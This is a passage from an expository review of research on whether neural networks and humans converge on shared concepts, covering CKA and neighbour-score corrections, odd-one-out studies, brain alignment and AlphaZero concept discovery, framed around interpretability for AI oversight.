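One is width, the number of neurons in a layer. For two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with n inputs and d neurons, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 neurons and 0.8 for 4,096. CKA rises with width because random lists of numbers become nearly perpendicular as they get longer. Each network's table then has large numbers on the diagonal, where an input is compared with itself, and small ones everywhere else, so any two such tables look similar. Real activations are less evenly spread than random numbers, so the effect on them is smaller, but it still grows with width. Width barely affects the neighbour score,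 since its chance level depends only on k and n.

The other is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision network should correspond to which layer of a language model, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two networks of 24 layers have 576 pairs, and two of 48 layers have 2,304. Because deeper networks have more pairs, their best score tends to be higher by chance alone.

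Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture goes with a random one, and recomputing everything, including the search for the best layers. They repeat this hundreds of times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, while a perfect score remains perfect.

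They then repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with 204 pairs, each consisting of a vision network and a language model. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's ability, so it shows the trend in similarity, not how similar the networks were.

| Score | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (as defined above) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
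| CKA with a built-in adjustment for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend largely disappears in the global scores but remains in the local ones. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs also fell to chance for most pairs. The networks increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it.

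All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure after the correction, so the networks have some global similarity. But the correction weakened the evidence that this similarity grows as language models improve.

### Did the correction remove a real trend?

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction might have removed the global trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because it depends on how many directions a layer's activations are spread over. The layer with the highest chance level needn't be the one with the best real match.

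Suppose the best-matching layer scores 0.5 and has a chance level of 0.1, while another layer has a chance level of 0.4. Correcting the best layer by its own chance level gives 0.44. But when the data are shuffled, the highest score will mostly come from the other layer, so correcting the maximum uses a chance level of about 0.4 and gives only 0.17. If larger models in a family have more layers with high chance levels, similarity to vision networks can appear to fall with model size when it hasn't.

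The team measured how CKA changed with size in four families of language models, using a rank correlation in which 1 means that CKA always rises with size and −1 that it always falls. Correcting the maximum changed the trend from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 for the first LLaMA models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When the team chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA results rest on three sizes each, which is too few to be statistically convincing but enough to reopen the question of global convergence.

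The same experiments also suggest that the local trend is weak evidence about where networks are heading, because its direction can depend on a routine choice in preparing the data. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme activations before comparing networks. Without that step, the middle-layer trends for BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects to the contrast between local and global because neighbour scores and CKA differ in two respects. Neighbour scores are local and use only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on distances. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a global score that ignores distances. It takes each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the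 inputs, and counts the links that two networks' trees have in common.

The number of shared links also rose with the ability of the models, even after correction. Next, the team gave each shared neighbour or link less weight if its length differed between the networks:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths after rescaling and τ now sets the tolerance. A 10% difference in length leaves a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, but less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. As the tolerance shrank, the trend flattened for neighbours and trees alike. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

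The global half of that conclusion is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the networks shared. The tree score therefore measures mostly the same thing as the neighbour score. The networks shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the team couldn't establish that the number shared grew with model size.

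### Neighbours in a larger crowd

Calling what the networks share "local" may also be misleading. An input's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%. If the collection has only a few pictures of cars, any competent network will put them together, because nothing else is closer.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with much larger collections of inputs. Measured on each input's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. A vision network and a language model can have different but equally sensible neighbours for the same input. For a photograph of a car, the vision network's nearest picture might be another car at the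 same angle, while the language model's nearest caption might describe the same make of car.

The overlap stayed stable when Shi and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of inputs instead of the nearest ten. They therefore attribute at least part of the fall to scale, because the ten nearest inputs in a larger collection are much closer together. That seems right, but it supports Koepke's reading of the original result, which is that the vision networks and language models shared broad categories but had much less in common within them.

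More detailed captions did not make vision and language networks as similar to each other as two vision networks are. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labelled photographs. The similarity between vision and language networks stopped rising at about 100 to 250 words. By then it was 83 to 92% of the similarity between two vision networks when measured by CKA, but 51 to 58% when measured by a score that ranks all the distances between representations. CKA gives most of its weight to a few directions along which the inputs vary most, so it can be high when only the coarse layout matches.

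The team also tested the prediction that as language models improved, their representations would keep getting more similar to those of vision models. Among 55 language models, the recent ones that did best on tests of knowledge and reasoning did not continue the earlier trend. Their similarity to vision models seemed to have levelled off.

The difference between coarse and fine categories matters for ontology identification. A shared category of cars would help an overseer find the part of a network that deals with cars. Shared broad categories would help less in telling a diamond from a good fake, because both belong to the same one and these networks diverge on details of that kind.

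### Evidence from connecting networks and from other data

A technique called stitching directly tests whether one network can use another's representation, which similarity scores don't show. Researchers attach the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and train only a simple map between them. If the combined network works, the later layers can use what the early layers computed. Huh and colleagues review several successes. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined vision networks trained on different collections of pictures and found early layers easier to exchange than late ones. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues connected a vision network to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined system could describe pictures and answer questions about them.

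These experiments are encouraging because a linear map is a very simple translation. But the researchers had to train the map, and it only had to preserve the information the task required. A map good enough for writing captions could still lose the information that distinguishes a real diamond from a fake.

Dravid and colleagues reported in 2023 that a range of vision networks contained neurons that responded to the same patterns, and called them Rosetta neurons. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on many vision and language networks and found that the networks' sparse features were usually more alike than their original activations.

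Their explanation is that each object has a small set of attributes, and that networks share the attributes but not the weight they give them. In their model, a network's activations for an object are

A(z ∗ m) + noise.

Here z is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes the object has, and it is the same for every network. The list m gives the strength of each attribute, ∗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and each column of A is the direction that represents one attribute. Both m and A can differ between networks. A spaniel and a terrier share so many attributes that they will be close together in any good network, but how close depends on m and A. This would explain why an object has similar neighbours in different networks, but at different distances.

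If the model is right, translation looks more feasible, because z is close to what people mean by a set of concepts. But the experiment only compares how the features arrange inputs. Two dictionaries can divide up the same arrangement differently, so the experiment doesn't show that the individual features match.

Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding networks represent common words more similarly than rare ones. The mismatch fell roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency, as errors usually do with more data. Networks therefore have least in common on rare concepts, which are also where an overseer would most need help.

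Pictures and captions both come from people, so models of matter make a useful comparison. In 2025, Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty networks trained on molecules, materials and proteins. Some took chemical formulas written as text, and others took the positions of atoms. On inputs like their training data, the networks that predicted best had similar representations, while the weaker networks' representations differed. On very different structures, nearly all the networks had similar representations that carried little information. Networks can therefore have similar representations because they have all learned the same thing or because none of them has learned much.

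### Similarity without learning, and learning without similarity

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, while models with random weights had 0.864. This result seems to undermine the idea that separately trained networks converge on the same representations. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture.

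That conclusion is probably too strong, because these are raw scores. With 800 inputs and 3,000 neurons, two unrelated sets of random numbers would have a CKA of about 0.79. Activations in an untrained network are likely to be spread over many directions, as random numbers are. Training tends to concentrate them in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, so the untrained models may have scored higher without having more in common. Shuffling the problems for each group would show how much of either score was chance. The comparison is a good reason to distrust raw CKA, but until someone runs that test, it doesn't show that training makes networks less alike.

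The other findings are harder to dismiss. The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), and the neighbour score showed the same pattern. If networks became alike by representing the world accurately, they should be more alike on the problems most got right, as they were for the mathematics problems. The greater similarity on problems most got wrong resembles the molecular networks' shared fallback on unfamiliar structures.

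Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to encode a problem in similar ways and then process it differently. An overseer who had translated one model's representation of a question couldn't assume that the same translation would work for another model's reasoning about it.

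Networks can also produce the same output in different ways. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that each draw a single picture, taking the position of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website that repeatedly bred new pictures from the ones visitors chose. The team trained other networks in the usual way to draw the same pictures. The outputs were almost identical, but the networks' internal representations differed. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. In the trained copy, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull.

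This proves that matching behaviour doesn't guarantee matching representations. It is weaker evidence about large models, since drawing one picture is an extremely narrow task. Huh and colleagues expect narrow tasks to allow many solutions, and predict convergence only for networks that have to do many things well.

### The world, the data or the architecture?

Shared architecture can't easily explain the results for pictures and captions. Shuffling the captions doesn't change either network, so any similarity that comes from their design alone remains in the shuffled scores, yet the real pairs score higher. Architecture is a more plausible explanation when two language models process the same text, because two problems that share many words may produce similar activations even in an untrained network.

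Shared human data is a more serious alternative to the explanation that networks converge because they learn the structure of the world. Koepke and colleagues think the broad overlap between vision and language models is what one would expect from training on overlapping material from the internet. People decide what to photograph, which pictures to publish and what to mention in captions. A vision network and a language model may both separate dogs from cars because people care about dogs and cars. The tests have the same bias, since collections of captioned pictures contain only things that somebody thought worth photographing and describing. If both networks had learned a grouping that people ignore, these tests would be unlikely to reveal it.

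Shared data can also produce shared mistakes. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, two networks might both learn a "cow" feature that partly detects grass, and the two features would look perfectly aligned. Landau and Keren similarly argue that the Platonic hypothesis risks confusing a spurious correlation with real representation.

A stronger version of the objection is that networks converge because all their training data, even data that contain no words, come through human instruments. Cameras record three bands of colour because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. This weakens one of Huh and colleagues' examples, in which the colours that occur together in photographs and the colour words that occur together in text both yield roughly the layout of colours that people perceive. The photographs came from devices designed for human eyes. Even the molecular networks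 learned from substances that chemists chose to study, and often from calculations that used approximations people had devised.

The objection is right that people select the data, but this doesn't explain the patterns within what they select. Chemists choose which molecules to put in a database, but the energy it takes to pull one apart doesn't depend on their choice. A DNA sequencer is a human instrument too, yet the regularities in its output exist whether or not anyone has a concept for them. The most plausible account combines the two explanations, with people choosing which part of the world networks learn about and much of what there is to learn in that part depending on the world itself. The molecular results favour this account because the networks took such different inputs, although they all learned from the same field of science.

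Which explanation is right may not matter much for today's language models. Even if they share broad categories because they learned from the same human writing, people can still use those categories. The explanation matters more for systems that learn mainly from their own experiments or from simulations. If the world's structure produces most of the convergence, such systems should develop many of the same categories as today's networks. If human selection produces most of it, a translation that works for every current model could fail for a system that collects its own data.

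## How closely do networks' concepts match human ones?

Networks could agree with one another and still divide the world differently from people. To test whether they do, researchers give people and networks the same task and compare the results. The most common is the odd-one-out task, in which someone sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Whether two objects are paired depends on the third. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but not if it is wine, because milk and wine have more in common.

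Choices like these can reveal the properties people use to judge similarity. A program gives each object a list of weights, one for each unnamed dimension, with no negative weights and as many zeros as possible. The similarity S of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, and the probability that people pair objects i and j when the third is k is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

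Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink. The tomato has a weight of 1 on food, milk and wine have 1 on both, and the table has 0 on both. People should then pair the tomato with milk 58% of the time if the third object is the table, but only 21% of the time if it is wine. The program adjusts the weights until probabilities like these fit the recorded choices. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

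The largest human dataset of this kind, THINGS, has 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 everyday objects. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same triplets to GPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as pictures, then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices. Many of the dimensions were familiar, such as animals, food and vehicles. For GPT-3.5, 31 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with at least one human dimension, and for Gemini, 42 did.

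The models had no dimensions for particular colours such as red or black, which people did use. They divided some categories more finely, with GPT-3.5 separating frozen treats from hot drinks and livestock from wild animals. GPT-3.5 couldn't have known the colours in the photographs because it received only general descriptions, but Gemini had the pictures. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared about 4,442 word concepts and found a similar gap. Models trained without sensory experience recovered the features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not the ones that do.

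Du and colleagues also report that people and both models shared 38 dimensions, but with a correlation threshold of only 0.2. At a correlation of 0.2, one dimension accounts for 4% of the variation in the other, and even at 0.4 it accounts for only 16%. With 1,854 objects, these matches are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are far too weak to show that a model and a person would apply a concept to the same things.

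### The same choice for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at such matches in VGG-16, an older image classifier, using 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they took the two images with the most similar activations as its chosen pair. From 20 million such choices they derived 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

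The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55. People relied mostly on what objects are or what they are for, while the network relied more on visual properties such as shape and colour, or on mixtures of the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. It was weaker in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

Many of VGG-16's dimensions still seemed easy to understand. The team tested their labels by mapping which parts of a picture affected a dimension, generating new pictures that scored highly on it, and altering the colour, shape or background of existing pictures. The results largely supported the labels. But when the team compared the network's "animal" dimension with the human one, they found that some animals scored very low on the network's, while cages and wire mesh scored high. This may be because photographs of animals often include cages. An overseer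 who used the network's dimension to detect animals would miss some of them and get false alarms from empty cages.

In a sizable fraction of triplets, the network made the same choice as people but relied on different dimensions. Matching choices are therefore weak evidence of a shared concept, even when the network's version has a sensible label and passes several tests.

### Rearranging a network to fit people

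If a network has the right information but gives it the wrong weight, researchers might be able to use human judgements to correct the weighting. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a linear transformation fitted to one set of human judgements also made networks agree better with people on two other sets.

A larger project used this idea to retrain the networks themselves. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as background colour and texture. THINGS has too few images to retrain a large network directly, since the network would fit those images too closely and forget much of what it had learned.

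Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, got around this by first making a teacher. They left a large vision network unchanged and trained a small adapter to convert its activations x into

x′ = Wx + b,

so that the similarities between converted activations predicted human choices, including how divided people were. A penalty kept W close to a plain rescaling, which preserved most of the network's existing neighbourhoods. The teacher then judged 10 million triplets drawn from over a million photographs, and the team trained other networks to match its judgements.

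They tested the results on new odd-one-out choices at three levels. A network that guessed would score 33.3%.

| Kind of triplet | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Differences within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two images of one class, one of another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

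Before retraining, the worst network did little better than chance on broad categories. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. This is compatible with Koepke's finding that networks share broad categories, because "broad" means different things in the two studies. A network can keep cars together and dogs together, as Koepke found, without placing dogs nearer to fish than to cars.

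The retrained networks beat people at two levels only because of how the team scored people. In the preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe a sample of 473 people and define the human score as how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. If 70% of people picked the starfish in every such triplet, a network that always picked it would score 100%, while people would average 70%. A score above the human one means the network is closer to the typical answer than most individuals are.

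Retraining also helped with tasks that didn't involve human similarity judgements. When the networks had to learn new categories from one labelled picture each, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. One became 2.7 times as accurate on a set of pet pictures. Accuracy on photographs that often mislead image classifiers rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The human arrangement therefore seems to capture something useful about the world, not just a quirk of the people in the study.

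The adapter may be the most encouraging part for ontology identification. Using only a linear map and an offset, it agreed with 61.7% of human choices, out of an estimated maximum of 66.67%, so most of what it needed must already have been in the network. This fits Bangachev's proposal that networks share attributes but give them different strengths. But the teacher learned to predict what people say, as ARC's human simulator does, so it would also learn any systematic mistakes people make. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves warn that perfect agreement with human judgement may not be desirable.

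### Categories and their best examples

People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 40 language models represent these differences in typicality, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s.

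They grouped each model's representations of the items and compared the groups with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. At their best layers, the models scored about 0.55. But within a category, the similarity between an item and the category name, such as "robin" and "bird", correlated only weakly with people's ratings of how typical the item was, at below 0.2 for most models.

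Shani and colleagues then asked whether models and people make the same trade-off between simple categories and informative ones. They scored each way of grouping the items by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group),

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. With eight items in two groups of four, for example, this is one bit. Fewer groups need fewer bits but usually put less similar items together, and a lower L is a better compromise. The models' groups scored better than the human categories at every number of groups tested. The paper concludes that models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that are statistically inefficient but more useful for flexible reasoning.

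The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The team made the models' groups with k-means, an algorithm that looks for groups whose members are close to the centre, which is what the second part of L rewards. Human categories weren't chosen to do well on this measure. The finding about typicality is harder to dismiss, but it concerns only one way of reading a model's activations. A model might represent how typical a robin is by some means other than the distance between two words.

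### Comparing networks with brains

Brain scans don't depend on what people say, although they raise other problems. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used CKA to compare 594 vision networks and 36 language models with scans of four people looking at thousands of photographs. The vision networks processed the same photographs, and the language models processed captions of them. Models with better benchmark results were more similar to the brains, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision networks.

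In a 2026 version of the study, *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, the correlations fell to 0.54 and 0.31 after the team controlled for model size. Performance then accounted for about 29% of the variation in similarity among language models, down from 79%. A real relationship probably remains, but raw CKA also rises with the width of a network's layers, and controlling for total parameter count may not fully remove that effect.

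The team also found that similarity to the brain rose early in training and helped predict later performance in nine of ten tests, while performance helped predict later similarity in only three. They suggest that brain-like representations may help networks develop later abilities. However, a network can learn one thing before another without the second depending on the first.

A high brain score may also reveal little about a network's detailed concepts. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) fitted weighted sums of vision networks' activations to brain activity. In almost every brain region, the best networks predicted a person's activity at least as well as another person's brain did. At that level, the score can't distinguish the networks from one another or show how they differ from people. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that nearly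 all of a network's similarity to the brain comes from fewer than ten dimensions, the ones it shares most widely with other networks. A network could therefore score well while having many other concepts that barely affect its score.

### Do larger models match people better?

Networks' concepts sometimes match human ones, but a network's size is an unreliable guide to how closely. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) found that the size and architecture of vision networks made essentially no difference to their agreement with human judgements, while training data and the training objective mattered much more. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, 2025) similarly found that parameter count had limited influence across more than 75 language models. In Shani's study, a model with 340 million parameters matched human categories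 as well as some models 100 times larger.

Other studies do find an effect of model size. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models came closer to human ratings of words on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites one paper in which larger models fit brain activity better and another in which they fit it worse after controlling for their longer lists of activations. A longer list gives researchers more numbers to fit to the same brain data.

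Findings also conflict on whether training after next-token prediction makes models more human-like. Studdiford found that training a model to follow instructions was among the strongest predictors of human-like similarity judgements. But *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models predicted people's behaviour slightly worse than their base models did, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The gap for instruction-following models grew in newer generations.

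Both findings could be right. Instruction training may help a model understand odd-one-out questions while making its choices less like people's varied and often mistaken ones. More predictable answers can't fully explain this difference, because the trained models also did worse at identifying people's most common response.

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of for predicting text. The lower scores of reasoning models are therefore the closest thing to evidence that reinforcement learning makes models less similar to people, but this evidence is indirect and the effects are small. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) found that models trained for different purposes differed in their similarity to brain activity, but notes that they also differed in their data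 and other training details. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train one base model in several ways and keep everything else the same.

### What a similarity score leaves out

Most of these tests use everyday objects that people can name and picture, such as dogs and chairs. People and networks are most likely to agree on these concepts because both have seen so many examples. Agreement is weaker elsewhere. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' judgements of sarcasm and slang resembled people's less than people's judgements resembled one another's. An overseer would care most about concepts such as fraud or consent, where the disputed cases matter more than the typical ones.

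The tests also combine many people's answers, so "the human concept" they measure is a kind of average that possibly nobody has exactly. Individual choices in the odd-one-out task vary so much that even an ideal model could predict only about two-thirds of them. Some of that variation is carelessness, but some may come from people having different concepts. The THINGS participants were English-speaking workers recruited online, and Muttenthaler and colleagues note that representations may vary between individuals and cultures.

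Researchers also tend to find dimensions that they recognise. The fitting method favours a few dimensions with no negative weights, partly because they are easier to interpret. Du and colleagues gave each dimension a single label, though they acknowledge that each reflects several attributes. They found 6 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 9 of Gemini's hard to interpret, compared with 4 of the human ones. These could include an unfamiliar concept, but they might also be mixtures or noise.

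A more serious problem is that a language model is trained on a lot of text about how people classify things, so it may predict their judgements without using the same concepts for anything else. Du and colleagues found that in Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both text and images, similarities based on its answers to odd-one-out questions had a correlation of 0.70 with human similarities, while those based on activations in its visual part had a correlation of only 0.42. Later parts of the model may have added the missing information, but the difference shows that a model's answers can look considerably more human than the representations behind them.

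An older experiment supports the same conclusion. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used several tasks to measure how people and GPT-3 arranged the same concepts. People's arrangements were much the same whichever task they did, but GPT-3's changed with the task. The arrangement derived from GPT-3's odd-one-out choices was close to the human ones, and accounted for 82% of the variation in the one derived from people's lists of features, so someone who ran only that test would have thought GPT-3's concepts very human. Newer models may be more consistent.

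### When a missing concept makes the known ones clash

All these comparisons start from human concepts and measure how well a network reproduces them. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) instead look for signs that the list of human concepts is incomplete. They imagine someone who thinks the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects moving closer to one pole to mean moving away from the other, but a diver who goes deeper gets closer to both. The two concepts seem to contradict each other until the person adds a third, depth.

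The method compares directions in a network's activations. Some stand for concepts that people have labelled, while a sparse autoencoder supplies others without labels. If s₁₂ is the similarity between two known concepts, and s₁₃ and s₂₃ are their similarities to an unlabelled one, the three are frustrated when

sign(s₁₂) ≠ sign(s₁₃ × s₂₃).

For the diver, all three similarities are negative, so the product on the right is positive and the signs disagree. The similarities weight each direction by how much it affects the network's answer to a chosen question, such as whether a treasure is nearby. In 50 simulations each of a round world and a flat one, frustration was significantly higher in the round world. Ordinary similarities between the same directions didn't distinguish the two worlds. Parisini and colleagues also detected frustration in networks trained on real text and images, and found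 that adding the missing concept to an interpretable model rearranged its known concepts so that they fit the network's better.

The method can't find every missing concept. In the simulated flat world, depth is also missing from the person's list, but it is unrelated to the distances to the poles, so its absence causes no conflict for the method to detect. The method also identifies only a direction, which people still have to interpret.

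It might still help with a case like ARC's vault. "The camera shows the diamond" and "the diamond is in the vault" normally go together. Tampering makes the first more likely and, because thieves do it, the second less likely. An unlabelled direction for tampering would therefore be frustrated with the other two, which would give overseers a reason to investigate it. But this depends on having the right direction for "in the vault". If the labels came from people who had only watched the video, that direction might instead represent "appears to be in the vault". Tampering would then make both known concepts more likely, so the method would find no clash.

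## Have networks been found to use concepts that people lacked?

In the diver example, the missing concept was depth, which is new only to somebody who thinks the Earth is flat. A network with a concept that no person had would be a stronger case for alien ontologies. To judge a candidate, we have to ask whether the network had a concept at all, whether the concept was new to people, and whether people could learn it.

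A surprising move by a game-playing program can come from a new idea, from an unusual use of old ideas, or from calculating further than people can. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished the commentators. People still cite it as an example of superhuman knowledge, but the surprise alone doesn't show which of the three explanations is right.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

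AlphaZero, a later program from the same company, DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Its training included no human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network. So if AlphaZero has alien concepts, it has them in addition to a largely familiar set.

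Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the additions. They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the difference was likely to involve something the program had learned late. In each position they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations, with as many zero entries as possible, such that

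v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines.

A direction can satisfy this in one position and be meaningless in others, so the team tested whether each one could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that rarely picked the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept, then trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

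A novelty test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. The team tried to rebuild each direction from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's own games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages. This filter is reasonable, but it is based on how people play, and a grandmaster may understand an idea without often using it.

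Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
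| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Given these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck.

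It's less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. The experiment with the student network addressed this possibility by using training on random positions as a comparison, but the experiment with the grandmasters had no comparison.

The concepts are hard to state. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking the opponent to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king, so White could soundly give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn in front of its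 own king. Strong players are familiar with every element of these plans. The grandmaster called one of the ideas useful but "not natural", and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Their best description is a plan that uses tactical threats for long-term and defensive ends. The grandmasters learned from examples, without needing a name for the concept. None of the tests described here changes the direction inside AlphaZero to see whether its play changes, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. So AlphaZero may use the concept as a unit, or the direction may pick out positions where several familiar considerations combine. This is still the best case of people learning something from a network's internals that they didn't already use, but it looks more like a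 new way of combining human concepts than a new ontology.

### A concept that the probe can no longer read

A different chess network seems at first to provide more dramatic evidence. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Lomasov and colleagues trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The better probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy had usually fallen to 50–65%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The paper concludes that the network drifts towards "alien representations" as it gets closer to choosing a move.

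The experiment found that some human concepts became harder to read, but it found no alien concept, and there are more ordinary explanations for the change. Two of the three probes read the activations only at the final token, which stands for the candidate move, so they would miss information about the rest of the board that might be stored at other tokens.

The third probe takes all 79 tokens as input but combines them with one fixed set of weights, so the weight on each token can't change with the knight's location. It was the least accurate, at 62% for knight outposts on ordinary chess, compared with 84% for the best probe. But its input includes everything the other two use, and with suitable weights it could make the same predictions as the simpler linear classifier. Its poor results must therefore come from how it was trained, not from missing information. In this study, a low score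 doesn't show that a concept is absent.

A human concept may also be missing from the last layers because earlier layers have already used it. Suppose an early layer detects a knight outpost and a middle layer uses it to raise the estimated value of a move. The last layers can use that estimate without representing the outpost, so its absence there wouldn't show that they use alien concepts.

Even the high accuracy in the early layers is hard to interpret. Those layers are close to the input, so a probe might detect a theme from the placement of a few pieces without the network having a concept of it. Training the same probes on a network with random weights would have helped to settle this, as it did for Othello.

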